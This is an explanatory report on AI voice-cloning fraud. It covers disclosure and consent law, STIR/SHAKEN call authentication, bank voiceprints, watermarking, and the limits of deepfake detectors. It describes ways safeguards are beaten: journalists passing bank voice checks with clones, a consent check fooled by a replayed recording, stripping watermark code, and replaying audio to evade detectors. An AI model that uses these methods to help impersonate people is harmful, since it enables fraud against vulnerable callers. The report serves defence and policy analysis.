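A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Article 5, the limits are €35 million and 7 percent. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts in each case. No regulator appears to have announced a fine over a voice agent yet, though the disclosure duty is only four months old.

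### China and the United Kingdom

China's labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require an audible mark on synthetic speech. Under the accompanying national standard, the mark can be a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The rhythm takes about a second and works in any language, but listeners have to know what it means, and the European Commission would not accept it on its own. Separate rules from 2022 require voice-editing services to have their users get consent from the person whose voice is being edited.

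The United Kingdom has no general law requiring automated callers to disclose that they are machines. Its 2003 privacy regulations require consent for automated marketing calls, much like the TCPA. In financial services, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also requires banks and insurers to communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand, to consider vulnerable customers and, where appropriate, to test their messages. A bank's bot could disclose that it is AI in every call and still breach this duty by confusing customers with dementia. The duty does not cover hospital bots.

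### One call in California and in Germany

Suppose a clinic's bot calls Ruth, who is 82 and has dementia, on her mobile. It confirms Thursday's appointment and asks whether her new blood-pressure tablets have made her dizzy.

In California, the clinic needs consent before it calls. The FCC considers a patient who gives a clinic her number to have consented to healthcare calls related to the reason she gave it. A 2015 FCC order lets someone else consent for Ruth while she is incapacitated. The bot must begin by naming the clinic. Because it asks about her health, state law also requires it to say at the start and end of the call that it is AI, and to explain how to reach a human. That law excludes administrative matters, so it would not apply if the bot only confirmed the appointment.

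The clinic complies with these rules once the bot has spoken the words, even if Ruth doesn't understand them and thinks the bot was a nurse. Disability law comes closer to requiring that she understand, because clinics must communicate effectively with disabled patients, but it mainly deals with aids such as interpreters and large print.

Ruth's confusion can end the calls. People may withdraw consent by any reasonable method, and the FCC's rule has no exception for those who do so by mistake. If Ruth takes the clinic's bot for a salesman and tells it never to call again, the clinic must stop calls of that kind within ten business days. Kelley Drye reports that the FCC has postponed until 31 January 2027 the part of the rule that would make one refusal stop automated calls on every subject. Until then, Ruth could still get reminders about other matters.

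Suppose Ruth lives in Hamburg. Germany's Unfair Competition Act requires consent for advertising calls, but a clinic checking on its own patient is not advertising. Data protection law and medical secrecy still apply, so the bot should confirm that it is speaking to Ruth before it mentions tablets. It must say that it is an AI calling for the clinic, even if the call is only about Thursday's appointment. If her husband takes the phone, it must tell him as well. The company that built the bot is responsible for designing it this way, unless the clinic had it developed and runs it under its own name.

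Ruth's understanding does matter here, because the Commission wants the information adapted to ensure "the full understanding" of people in vulnerable groups. If Ruth seems to think the bot is a nurse, it has to correct her. But the clinic does not have to prove that she understood. A regulator could act against a bot that ignores signs of confusion, but probably not against one that corrected Ruth twice, even if she still believed it was a nurse.

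German law sets a higher standard if the call moves on to treatment. The Civil Code requires a clinician to explain treatment in person or, in simple cases, by phone. If the patient cannot consent, the clinic needs a decision from her representative, unless a valid advance directive covers the treatment. Under Section 630e, the patient must still get an explanation suited to her understanding, as far as she can take it in. A bot could remind Ruth to take her tablets, but it could not obtain her consent to new ones.

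California and Germany also require consent if the bot stores a recording, and recording a confidential call without consent can be a crime in both.

### What happened after the cloned-Biden calls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to suggest they save their votes for November. ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices* reports that investigators traced many of the calls to Lingo Telecom, a carrier in Texas. Lingo then cut off Life Corporation, the customer that had sent them. New Hampshire's attorney general ordered Life Corporation to stop breaking the state's voter-suppression law, and the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls.

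The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning the calls. In September 2024, the FCC fined him $6 million for spoofing caller ID to show the phone number of a former state party official, not for cloning a voice. New Hampshire also charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, the National Law Review reports. The FCC alleged that Lingo had vouched for the displayed number without checking that its customer had a right to use it.

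The FCC has also enforced the consent rule against calls that did not use AI. In 2020, two activists sent recorded calls that falsely warned voters, mainly in Black areas, about the risks of postal voting. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. The agency did not need to prove that the messages were false, because the calls had reached mobile phones without consent.

### Do these laws bind only honest callers?

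Disclosure rules mostly don't deter criminals. The gangs in the Massachusetts and Montreal cases already faced long prison sentences for fraud, so a fine for failing to announce a synthetic voice would hardly have changed their plans. EU law treats a gang that regularly makes money from cloned voices as a professional user with a duty to label them, but such a gang is unlikely to comply.

The consent rule helps somewhat more, because a prosecutor or victim does not have to prove deceit. The FCC also argues that people learn from the rule to be cautious about an AI voice they did not agree to hear. That depends on listeners recognising that the voice is AI, which they do poorly.

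Liability can still reach companies whose services a dishonest caller needs, and carriers are the clearest case. Lingo could be located, could lose its licence and could pay a fine, and Life Corporation lost its service before any court had ruled. Phone companies must also describe their defences against robocalls in an FCC database, and other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that is missing from it. In July 2026, the FCC (2026) proposed tighter requirements for the database and said that it had already removed some companies, which cut them off from US phone networks.

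This pressure works best against mass calling, because thousands of identical calls leave a pattern that a carrier can notice and an investigator can trace. A grandparent scam call may be one of a few dozen calls made from a prepaid phone that day, which would not look unusual to the carrier.

Liability for toolmakers is weaker so far. The FTC's proposal would reach a company that sells cloning software only if it kept selling to someone it had reason to think was an impersonator. In the EU, Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic speech so that software can detect it, and the Commission gives speech in a specific person's voice as an example. But listeners cannot hear the mark, and live speech that nobody records may be exempt where marking is not technically feasible.

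The duty is also hard to apply to software that criminals use. It covers finished open-source systems but not free components such as models, although the Commission encourages the makers of those components to add marking. Some downloadable voice models probably count as components. A company outside the EU that does not sell there is also not bound just because someone uses its software in Europe without permission. If a fraudster downloads a model and removes any marking code, regulators have no supplier to fine, although he still needs a phone line and a way to collect the money.

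## Can the identity of a caller be proved?

A caller needs a number from a phone company, which usually knows something about its customer. Since 2021, large American carriers have had to send some of this information with each call, under a pair of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, counts more than 1,900 participating companies, by far the most in any country.

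STIR/SHAKEN checks the phone number, a bank's voiceprint checks the speaker's voice, and a family code word checks whether the caller knows a shared secret. A caller can therefore pass one of these checks and fail another.

### How a carrier signs a call

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, also explains how the present system works:

1. The carrier gets a digital certificate, which links its name to a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. To qualify, it needs an entry in the FCC's robocall database.
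2. When a customer dials, the carrier that puts the call on the internet phone network chooses one of three levels of confidence, A, B or C.
3. It writes a short record with the caller's number, the level and its own name, signs the record with the secret key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
4. Any carriers in between pass the record on.
5. The receiving carrier checks the signature with the public key. If somebody has altered the record on the way, the check fails.
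6. The receiving carrier combines the result with other information and blocks the call, labels it or puts it through. Some phones show a tick beside a level A number.

| Level | Does the carrier know its customer? | Has it confirmed that the customer may use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

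### A fraudster with the highest level

Suppose a man registers a company called Beacon Legal Services and opens an account with an internet phone company, which assigns him a Boston number. He calls a grandmother there, plays a few seconds of her grandson's cloned voice, and then says he is the grandson's lawyer.

His carrier put the call on the network itself. It knows its customer, because he has an account and has shown identification. It also knows that he may use the number, because it gave it to him. These are the three conditions for level A, so the carrier signs the call at that level. The grandmother's carrier finds the signature valid, and her mobile may show a tick.

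Everyone has followed the rules, and the signed record is true, but it covers only the right to use a number. Neither carrier has checked what Beacon Legal Services does or who is speaking. The signature would help investigators afterwards, because it names the carrier that holds the man's account details. If he opened the account with a stolen identity, they may not get much further.

If he displayed a real law firm's number instead, a careful carrier would sign the call at level B, because it could not confirm his right to use that number. But the FCC found that Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 of the cloned-Biden calls, all of which were spoofed.

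Honest callers can get a lower level than a fraudster. A hospital may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another. The second company cannot directly verify that the hospital owns the number, so it would normally sign the calls at level B. Convo, a relay service that lets deaf people make calls through a sign-language interpreter, told the FCC that its users' calls might get level C, and that carriers could then block them or mark them as spam.

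### How many calls arrive with a signature?

According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share the company had seen. TransNexus sells call-signing software and draws its figures from hundreds of phone companies that use it. Level A calls made up 33.8 percent of all calls.

The level does carry some information. TransNexus classed 1.6 percent of level A calls as robocalls, against 3.8 percent at level B and 7.8 percent at level C. But so many calls have level A that a large share of the signed robocalls have it too:

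$$\frac{33.8 \times 1.6}{33.8 \times 1.6 + 5.7 \times 3.8 + 8.0 \times 7.8} \approx 0.39$$

Here 5.7 and 8.0 are the percentages of calls with levels B and C. About four in ten signed robocalls therefore have the highest level. This is a rough estimate because the three levels add up to only 47.5 percent of calls, and TransNexus does not account for the other signed calls. Some robocalls are also lawful, and a grandparent scam call that a person dials by hand would probably not count as a robocall.

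Other estimates start from calls already identified as illegal or spoofed. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises findings by the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspect calls to their source. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, analyses 1.9 billion call events a day. The FCC's 2026 proposal cites figures from Numeracle, a caller-verification company, and from the American Bankers Association.

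| Calls examined | Share with a signature |
|---|---|
| Suspect calls that the Industry Traceback Group traced in 2025 | 65% signed by the originating carrier, at any level |
| Illegal calls (Numeracle) | 48% at level A |
| 12,900 calls that spoofed 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers (American Bankers Association) | More than half at level A or B |
| Confirmed spoofed calls, first half of 2026 (TNS) | 17% at level A |

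The last row is the most damaging for the system. A spoofed call should never get level A, although an illegal call from a lawfully obtained number can deserve it, as the Boston example shows. Each spoofed call with level A therefore means that a carrier made a mistake, skipped a check or lied, or that somebody hacked a customer's account. The Industry Traceback Group found about 75 cases of spoofed numbers with level A in 2025, and about 45 cases of calls from a hacked calling platform. All these figures come from companies or industry groups with an interest in stricter rules or in selling better checks. They also sample different calls, so the differences between the rows can't be read as a trend.

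### Why older equipment loses the signature

The signed record travels in a text field of the message that sets up an internet call. Older telephone switches use a different kind of setup message, which has no place for the record. A call that passes through one of these switches keeps its number but loses the signed record. This can happen in the middle of a route, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment.

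Under a new FCC rule in 2025, carriers had to sign calls with their own certificates rather than a third party's. More than 550 companies joined the signing system that year, most between June and September. Yet only 38.0 percent of calls arrived signed in September, the lowest share in 18 months, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). More carriers were signing calls, but many signatures were lost on the way, which TransNexus attributes to older segments of the route.

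TNS reports that about 85 percent of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers is signed, compared with about 20 percent among smaller carriers. Someone whose landline comes from a small rural company is therefore less likely to benefit, and a corded phone without a screen could not show a tick even when a call is signed.

A missing signature also hurts honest callers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) warns that carriers further along the route may block unsigned calls or label them as spam, which could stop a clinic from reaching a patient.

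Engineers have proposed sending the record by a separate route. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) examines one such method, in which the originating carrier deposits the record with an online service and the receiving carrier collects it there, regardless of the equipment the call passes through. In April 2025, the FCC proposed requiring companies with older networks to adopt a method of this kind, though it would prefer that they replace the equipment. In March 2026, the FCC (2026) made it easier for them to retire old networks.

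### Stricter rules for carriers

Signing is only as trustworthy as the companies allowed to do it, and few have lost the right. In December 2024, the FCC moved to remove more than 2,000 entries from its robocall database. STI-GA checked its own members against those entries and found 52 possible matches, but by the end of 2025 only seven companies faced losing their signing rights as a result. It revoked the rights of far more companies over paperwork, 99 for not paying their fees and 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate them. Some companies removed from the FCC database had filed again or had a second entry under another name. STI-GA says the system was never meant to be a complete solution.

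In December 2025, the FCC (2025) tightened the conditions for internet phone companies to get numbers directly. On 19 November 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

Its May 2026 proposal goes further. It would specify what a carrier must know before using each level, require carriers to vet the companies that send them calls, and have STI-GA report on its enforcement every quarter. These changes would reduce false claims about numbers but would not change the level that Beacon Legal Services deserves.

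A separate proposal from April 2026 would come closer to stopping the man behind that company. It would require carriers to collect a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from new and renewing customers. Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, reports that 16 groups objected on privacy grounds, and he argues that the plan would help government surveillance. The plan could also make it harder for people without identity documents to keep a phone, and a gang could still pay someone else to open the account.

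### Blocking foreign calls and showing names

The United Kingdom has concentrated on calls from abroad that display a British number. Ofcom already expects phone companies to block those that spoof UK landline numbers, which is fairly easy because landlines can't be taken abroad. BT stopped up to one million calls a day in its first month of blocking, according to Ofcom's *Clamping down on scam calls from abroad*.

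Mobile numbers are harder to verify because a British customer on holiday in Spain makes genuine calls from abroad. Under the approach in Ofcom's *Scam calls from abroad spoofing UK mobile numbers*, the first British company to receive a call from abroad showing a British mobile number marks the number as withheld. The number reappears only if the customer's home network confirms that the phone is roaming. MLex's *Mobile phone providers face new UK rules for cracking down on scammers* (2026) reports that the final guidance of July 2026 keeps the principle of withholding the number.

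The call still gets through, so the protection depends on people being less willing to answer it. Ofcom (2025) found that people trust calls from UK mobile numbers more than withheld or international ones, which suggests that fewer will answer a withheld call. But a grandson who really is stranded abroad may also appear as "withheld" if his network can't confirm that he is roaming. Fraudsters can get around the rule by using SIM cards inside the country, so a companion rule limits the number of calls or messages from a pay-as-you-go card.

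The same approach might achieve less in the United States. The Industry Traceback Group traced about half of its suspect calls to a foreign source in 2020 and fewer than one in ten in 2025. Part of this drop may not be real, because companies report their own location and the group found some that had registered under stolen identities.

India has chosen to display the caller's name. In October 2025, its telecoms regulator, TRAI (2025), cleared the way for a service that takes the name from SIM registration records. Subscribers get the service by default but can opt out, and the government expected it to cover the whole country by 31 March 2026, according to BOOM's *India To Roll Out Verified Caller Name Feature Nationwide By 2026*. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) proposes something similar, requiring a carrier that tells customers a call has level A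 to also show them a verified name.

| Approach | What it makes harder | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signing calls (US) | Displaying a number one has no right to use | Fraud from a lawfully obtained number |
| Blocking or withholding foreign calls (UK) | Posing as a domestic caller from abroad | Calls from inside the country |
| Showing the registered name (India) | Posing as a bank from a private phone | A SIM card in somebody else's name |

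A displayed name helps most when the caller claims to represent an institution. It is suspicious if a supposed bank employee's call shows a stranger's name, but a caller posing as a grandson can easily say that the police took his phone and he borrowed this one. Blind people would need the phone to read the name aloud, and people with older landlines might not see it at all.

### Voiceprints at the bank

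A network check can identify the phone but not the person using it, so banks have tried to recognise customers by voice. When a customer enrols, software turns their speech into a list of numbers, much as the speaker encoder in a cloning program does. On later calls it makes a new list, scores how similar the two are, and accepts the caller if the score passes a threshold. A very high threshold would shut out genuine customers with a cold, a poor line or speech changed by a stroke.

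Cloning programs are designed to do well on the same kind of score. In the tests by Clark and colleagues described earlier, clones scored higher for similarity to the target speaker than second recordings of the speaker's real voice did, so any threshold that accepted the typical genuine recording would have accepted the typical clone too. A bank's software would produce different scores, but it also measures resemblance.

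Journalists have shown that a cloned voice can pass voice checks on the phone. In 2023, after some failed attempts, Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account by phone with a clone of his voice and his date of birth. The Guardian did much the same with the self-service line of Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, and in 2024 a BBC reporter got past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. These reporters were attacking their own accounts, so they knew the other answers and could record as much of the voice as they liked. A stranger would have to find those details first, though stolen data often includes a date of birth.

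Lloyds responded that its voice check was optional, safer than traditional security questions, and one of several layers of protection. It may be right about security questions, since a birthday or a mother's maiden name is often easy to look up. But in July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorisation to move large sums.

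A bank can rely less on a matching voice if it also checks that the call comes from the customer's registered phone, or asks the customer to approve a payment in its app. An app can also help customers verify the bank. Since 2023, the British bank Monzo's app has shown whether the bank is currently on the phone to the customer. This protects customers from a fake "fraud department" without requiring them to judge a voice, provided they have a smartphone and think to check the app.

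### Calling back and asking for a code word

Families have no registered devices or signed records, but they can use a simpler check, which is to hang up and ring the relative or institution on a number they already have. This defeats voice clones, spoofed numbers and human impostors. In Britain, people can dial 159 to reach most large banks, so they don't have to search for a number while frightened.

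As the Chicago experiment showed, the number used to call back has to come from somewhere other than the caller. Calling back was once risky on British landlines even with the correct number, because the line could stay open for a minute or more after the recipient hung up. Fraudsters stayed on the line and played a recorded dialling tone, so victims who thought they were ringing the bank were still connected to the fraudster. Phone companies have since cut the delay to seconds.

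A harder problem is that someone kept on the line by a caller needs another person or a second phone to check with the relative. Deborah Del Mastro called her daughter only after the supposed kidnapper had finished with her, when her daughter was not at the grocery store where he had promised to release her. The relative may also not answer, which a frightened mother can take as confirmation of the kidnapping. A list of several people to call would make that less likely.

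The second check is a code word that only the family knows. Arshad reports this advice from Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati, whose research finds that people drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. A fraudster who has cloned a voice would still need the word, and unlike a voice, the family can change it if it leaks. A pet's name is a poor choice because it probably appears in the same online videos that supplied the voice. A fraudster could also ring the grandson first, in his grandmother's cloned voice, and ask him to remind her of the word.

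Hyun's advice does not come from a trial, so it leaves open how often frightened people would use a code word correctly. They would have to remember that one exists, think to ask for it, and hold firm when the sobbing caller says he can't remember. If people managed each step 80 percent of the time (an illustrative figure), the check would work in about half of all calls:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

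In laboratory experiments, people under acute stress generally recall learned material less well, which gives some reason for concern that they will forget an agreed word. The caller may also forget it. A real grandson in a police station may not remember a word he agreed to three years ago, and his grandmother would then refuse to help him.

For people with dementia, the evidence is also indirect. Therapists have taught names and small routines to people with mild to moderate dementia through spaced retrieval, which means asking for the same fact at gradually longer intervals. This suggests some people could learn a code word. But reciting a word when a therapist asks for it is easier than thinking of it unprompted while a stranger is shouting. A card beside the phone saying "Hang up and ring Anna", with her number, relies less on memory than a code word does, but the person still has to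 notice the card and trust it over the voice.

### When the safer check needs eyes

Banks and agencies that stop trusting voices tend to turn to cameras and screens. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how this affects blind and low-vision people who use US government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, 11 of them totally blind. (Parts of the paper put the number of interviews at 13.)

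Online identity checks often ask for a photograph of an identity document, a selfie, or a face held in the right part of the screen. One woman tried several times to upload pictures of her ID, failed, and could no longer open her benefit letters. A man checked whether he had photographed the correct side by running the picture through text-recognition software or an AI program. Each time another participant fetched a one-time code from her email, the page had already reset and sent a new one.

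Going to an office did not solve the problem. The terminals had no raised buttons or braille, so participants needed a companion to read the screen, and they had to speak their Social Security numbers aloud in a public waiting room. Oommen and Sharma argue that inaccessible checks are therefore insecure. Rather than give up, people who need the benefit hand their details to a friend, a volunteer or a stranger on a video-assistance app.

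The phone had been the most accessible route for several of them, but both callers and the people they call now have reason to doubt who is on the line. One participant said that she could not tell AI copies of voices from real ones. After an attempted phone fraud and other incidents among people she knew, she had stopped answering unknown numbers. That protects her from strangers, but she would also miss a call from a hospital whose number she didn't recognize. In early 2025, Social Security announced that it would end identity checks by phone for many services and require people to use its website or visit an office. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare.

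Ten of 13 interviewees raised concerns about AI and identity fraud, but only 3 of the 219 Reddit posts did. The researchers had asked the interviewees directly about AI that mimics voices, which probably explains much of the difference. The study can't show how often blind people fail these checks, or whether anyone has ever used a voice clone to pass one while impersonating a blind person. It is useful because it shows how a safeguard fails, and the same failure could happen at a bank that replaces its voice check with a selfie.

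The same kind of check can be accessible or not, depending on its design. One man could use Apple's Face ID on his own because sounds and vibrations guide him into position, but ID.me, a service that checks identities for the government, gave him only visual cues. Two others preferred fingerprints. Participants wanted several ways to prove who they were, because any single method excludes some people. One had shown his documents to a trained employee over a video call, which worked well, but he said companies almost never offer this. Fingerprints and Face ID also need a suitable device, so a blind person with only a landline would still need an employee with the time and authority to check their identity another way.

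## Can software stop a cloned voice, at its source or during the call?

Code words and callbacks work only if a frightened person remembers to use them. Software could provide part of the protection instead. A company that sells voice cloning can refuse to copy a voice without its owner's consent, and a phone can analyse a call in progress and warn the person who answered it.

### What a seller can check

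The most common control is a consent check. In its weakest form, the customer ticks a box to confirm that they have the right to use the voice. In a stronger form, the seller displays a sentence, records the customer reading it aloud, and compares the recording with the sample to be cloned. Some sellers also block the voices of politicians and celebrities. Others add a watermark, a hidden signal in the sound that software can detect later. A seller can also keep payment details and a log of what each account produced, so that police can trace a recording to a customer.

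Lists of blocked voices protect public figures such as presidents, but not ordinary people such as the grandsons whom scammers impersonate. The spoken consent check, like a bank voiceprint, can be fooled by a fraudster who already has a clone from another company or who uses voice conversion, since either method can produce any sentence in the victim's voice. The check therefore mostly stops people who don't already have a clone.

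Tracing a cloned voice to its source worked after the calls that imitated Biden in January 2024. The security company Pindrop analysed a recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made the voice, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. But family-emergency scam calls rarely leave a recording to analyse.

### Consumer Reports tries six products

In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of six cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six sellers fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

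According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which required only a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript required the researchers to record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports said this was easy to get round. Resemble AI required speech recorded on the spot, and the researchers met this requirement by playing a recording from a computer.

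Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address. Three of the six sellers (Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT) did little to prevent a fraudulent clone and would have had little to tell the police about who made it.

The test shows what the products allowed, but not how many fraudsters use them. According to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025), Consumer Reports recommended a consent script unique to each customer, payment details for tracing, watermarks, and blocks on public figures and on phrases common in scams. Blocking common scam phrases would be hard to do well, because a line from a fraud script, such as "Grandma, I've had an accident", could also come from an audiobook.

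Little seems to have changed since then. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the FTC to finish its proposed rule against impersonating individuals, but the FTC did not do so that year. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in July 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the test, so it is unclear whether the other sellers have tightened their checks. The clearest progress is on watermarks, because the EU now requires sellers to mark synthetic speech from existing products as well as new ones.

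### What a phone line does to a watermark

A typical modern watermark comes from two programs trained together. One adds a faint pattern to the speech, and the other learns to find it. Meta's AudioSeal, released in 2024, works this way. During training, the developers also compress and distort the marked speech so that the programs learn to use a pattern that survives these changes.

Phone calls are especially damaging to audio watermarks. A traditional line removes any part of the watermark above its frequency limit. Older mobile networks remove more, because their most common format carries at most 12,200 bits of speech a second, compared with 64,000 on a landline. That format sends a short description of the voice (roughly, the shape of the mouth and throat and the buzz of the vocal cords), from which the receiving phone rebuilds the sound. The first details lost are the ones listeners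 would not miss, and a watermark has to be hidden in details like these so that listeners don't notice it.

Designers can try to help a watermark survive a phone call by putting it in the frequencies that the line carries, making it stronger, or repeating it. But a stronger watermark is easier to hear, and a repeated one needs a longer clip, which is a problem when a cloned voice may speak for only a few seconds. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) reports that none of the nine watermarking methods tested withstood all 22 kinds of distortion and deliberate attack.

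A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a voice is real. A watermark that survives is good evidence that the voice is synthetic, but not that the call is fraudulent, because a hospital's bot would carry the same kind of mark. No phone maker appears to check calls for watermarks yet. Watermarks would be most useful to investigators who have a good recording, such as the voicemail in the Osceola County sheriff's voice.

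### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls applies to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because no company oversees their use of it. Claburn reports that the Consumer Reports study's author conceded that open-source cloning software complicates matters.

A developer can do little to control a voice model after releasing its code. In 2025 Resemble AI published Chatterbox, a free model that watermarks everything it produces. The program adds the watermark in a separate step after generating the speech, and since the code is public, a user can delete that step.

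A developer can also release a model without the part needed to clone new voices. When ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 in 2025, it held back the component that processes a new speaker's recording, so people could not clone a voice of their choice without going through the company. This restricts only that model, and the Qwen and Zyphra models described earlier came with cloning included.

Controls on commercial voice-cloning services still have some value, because a gang that can't install software will use whatever website is easiest. But these controls matter less as free models become easier to run, and a criminal needs to get past them only once.

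### How a detector tells real speech from fake

An acoustic detector ignores the words and examines the sound. It works on a few seconds of speech at a time:

1. The software turns the clip into a long series of numbers that describe how the sound changes from moment to moment.
2. A neural network, trained on thousands of clips labelled real or fake, gives the clip a score.
3. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the software reports the speech as synthetic.

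A detector's threshold matters as much as its neural network. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech. A rate of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

The best-known contest for these detectors is ASVspoof. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes its fifth edition, which used recordings of people reading audiobooks in English. Volunteers made the fakes, and some clips had been altered specifically to fool detectors. According to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), contestants had eight kinds of attack to train on and eight more for development, and faced sixteen in the final test.

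The organisers' two detectors did badly on that test, with equal error rates of about 29 and 36 percent. The best entry trained only on the contest's data reached 8.6 percent, and the best entry allowed to use other data reached 2.6 percent.

The large difference between the last two figures comes mainly from models trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech before they are trained to detect fakes. *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024) reports contest entries with and without such models. The detector built on the contest's data alone had no noteworthy results, while a combination that used pre-trained models had very competitive ones.

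### What happens with unfamiliar voices and real phones

An error rate of 2.6 percent is impressive, but to work on real calls, a detector must handle voice generators that were not in its training data and audio that has passed through a phone. Detectors do worse in tests of those conditions.

| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, fakes sent over phone and internet lines, best entry | 1.3% |
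| ASVspoof 2021, compressed clips that included fakes from other collections, best entry | 15.6% |
| A leading open detector on ordinary clips | 4.7% |
| The same detector when the fakes had been played aloud and recorded again | 18.2% |
| The same detector after retraining with simulated room echoes | 11.0% |

The first row suggests that a phone line alone won't necessarily defeat a detector if its developers prepare for it. In *SONAR*, described at the start, removing the high frequencies also ruined a detector only until the researchers retrained it. But the fakes in the first row came from systems dating from 2019 or earlier. The detectors in the second row faced fakes from other sources, and the organisers concluded that the detectors generalised poorly from one collection to another.

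The last three rows come from *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller and colleagues, 2025). They matter because a fraudster with no technical skill may well play the cloned voice through a loudspeaker held up to a phone. This adds real room echo and microphone sound, which makes the fake harder to detect.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had come across online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio in many languages. Open-source detectors scored 48 percent lower on this audio than on older tests. On the scale used, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so even a perfect score would fall to 0.52. Commercial detectors and open-source ones retrained on some of the new clips did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

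Developers can retrain detectors on each new voice generator, but criminals can use the generator as soon as it comes out. Virus scanners have a similar problem. None of these tests used emotional speech over a real phone call, as a family-emergency scam would.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a phone checks every call with a detector that makes 5 percent errors of each kind, a good result on unfamiliar voices. Suppose also that one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice. Of 10,000 calls, 10 are cloned and 9,990 are not:

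$$\text{true alerts: } 10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \qquad \text{false alerts: } 9{,}990 \times 0.05 \approx 500$$

$$\text{share of alerts that are right: } \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 499.5} \approx 1.9\%$$

Although the detector classifies 95 percent of calls correctly, more than 98 percent of its alerts are false. In a year, someone who gets five calls a day would see about 91 false alerts, or one every four days, and about 1.7 true ones.

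Even with the 2.6 percent equal error rate of the best ASVspoof 5 entry, only 3.6 percent of a detector's alerts would be right. For half to be right, the detector would have to catch 95 percent of clones while flagging only about one genuine call in 1,000. An equal error rate doesn't show how many clones a detector would miss when set to flag so few genuine calls.

Checking fewer calls helps more. If a phone skips calls from known numbers and tests only suspicious ones, and one in 20 of those is cloned, half of its alerts will be correct at the same 5 percent error rate.

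Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices could not reliably identify fraud. It would flag a hospital's bot and a man with motor neurone disease who types his words for a synthetic voice to speak. But it would miss the human scammer posing as a lawyer, who does most of the talking in a family-emergency scam.

### Detectors that follow the conversation

The other kind of detector examines what the caller asks for, whether or not the voice is real. One program turns the call into text, and a second estimates whether the text resembles a fraud. In an example from Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, and the phone warns its owner by sound, vibration and a message on the screen.

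Software that checks what a caller says suits the family-emergency call, since a demand for cash, bail and secrecy is suspicious in anyone's voice. But people also talk about fraud innocently. *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) tests small language models on invented Korean calls of this sort, including one in which someone tells a friend about a stranger who offered money for the use of a bank account. The transcript contains all the warning signs, although neither speaker is a fraudster.

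The main systems differ in what they check and whom they cover.

| System | What it checks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Scam Detection | What the caller says | Eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets; some Samsung phones in the US, Canada, India and Japan |
| Google's fake call detection | Whether a contact's own phone placed the call | Android 12 or later, worldwide, if both people use Google's phone app |
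| LG Uplus's ixi-O app | What the caller says, and whether the voice is synthetic | Users of the app in South Korea |
| Samsung's voice phishing alert | What the caller says | Two folding phones in South Korea, as of August 2025 |
| Bell Canada's spoofed-call detection | Whether the number is false | Any Android phone or iPhone on Bell's networks, including its budget brands |

The first two rows show the situation in December 2026, as reported in Sharma's *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (2026). The other rows draw on GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), Shaik's *Samsung details how Galaxy phones protect people from voice phishing* (2025), and Telecompaper's *Bell launches AI-powered spoofed call detection service*.

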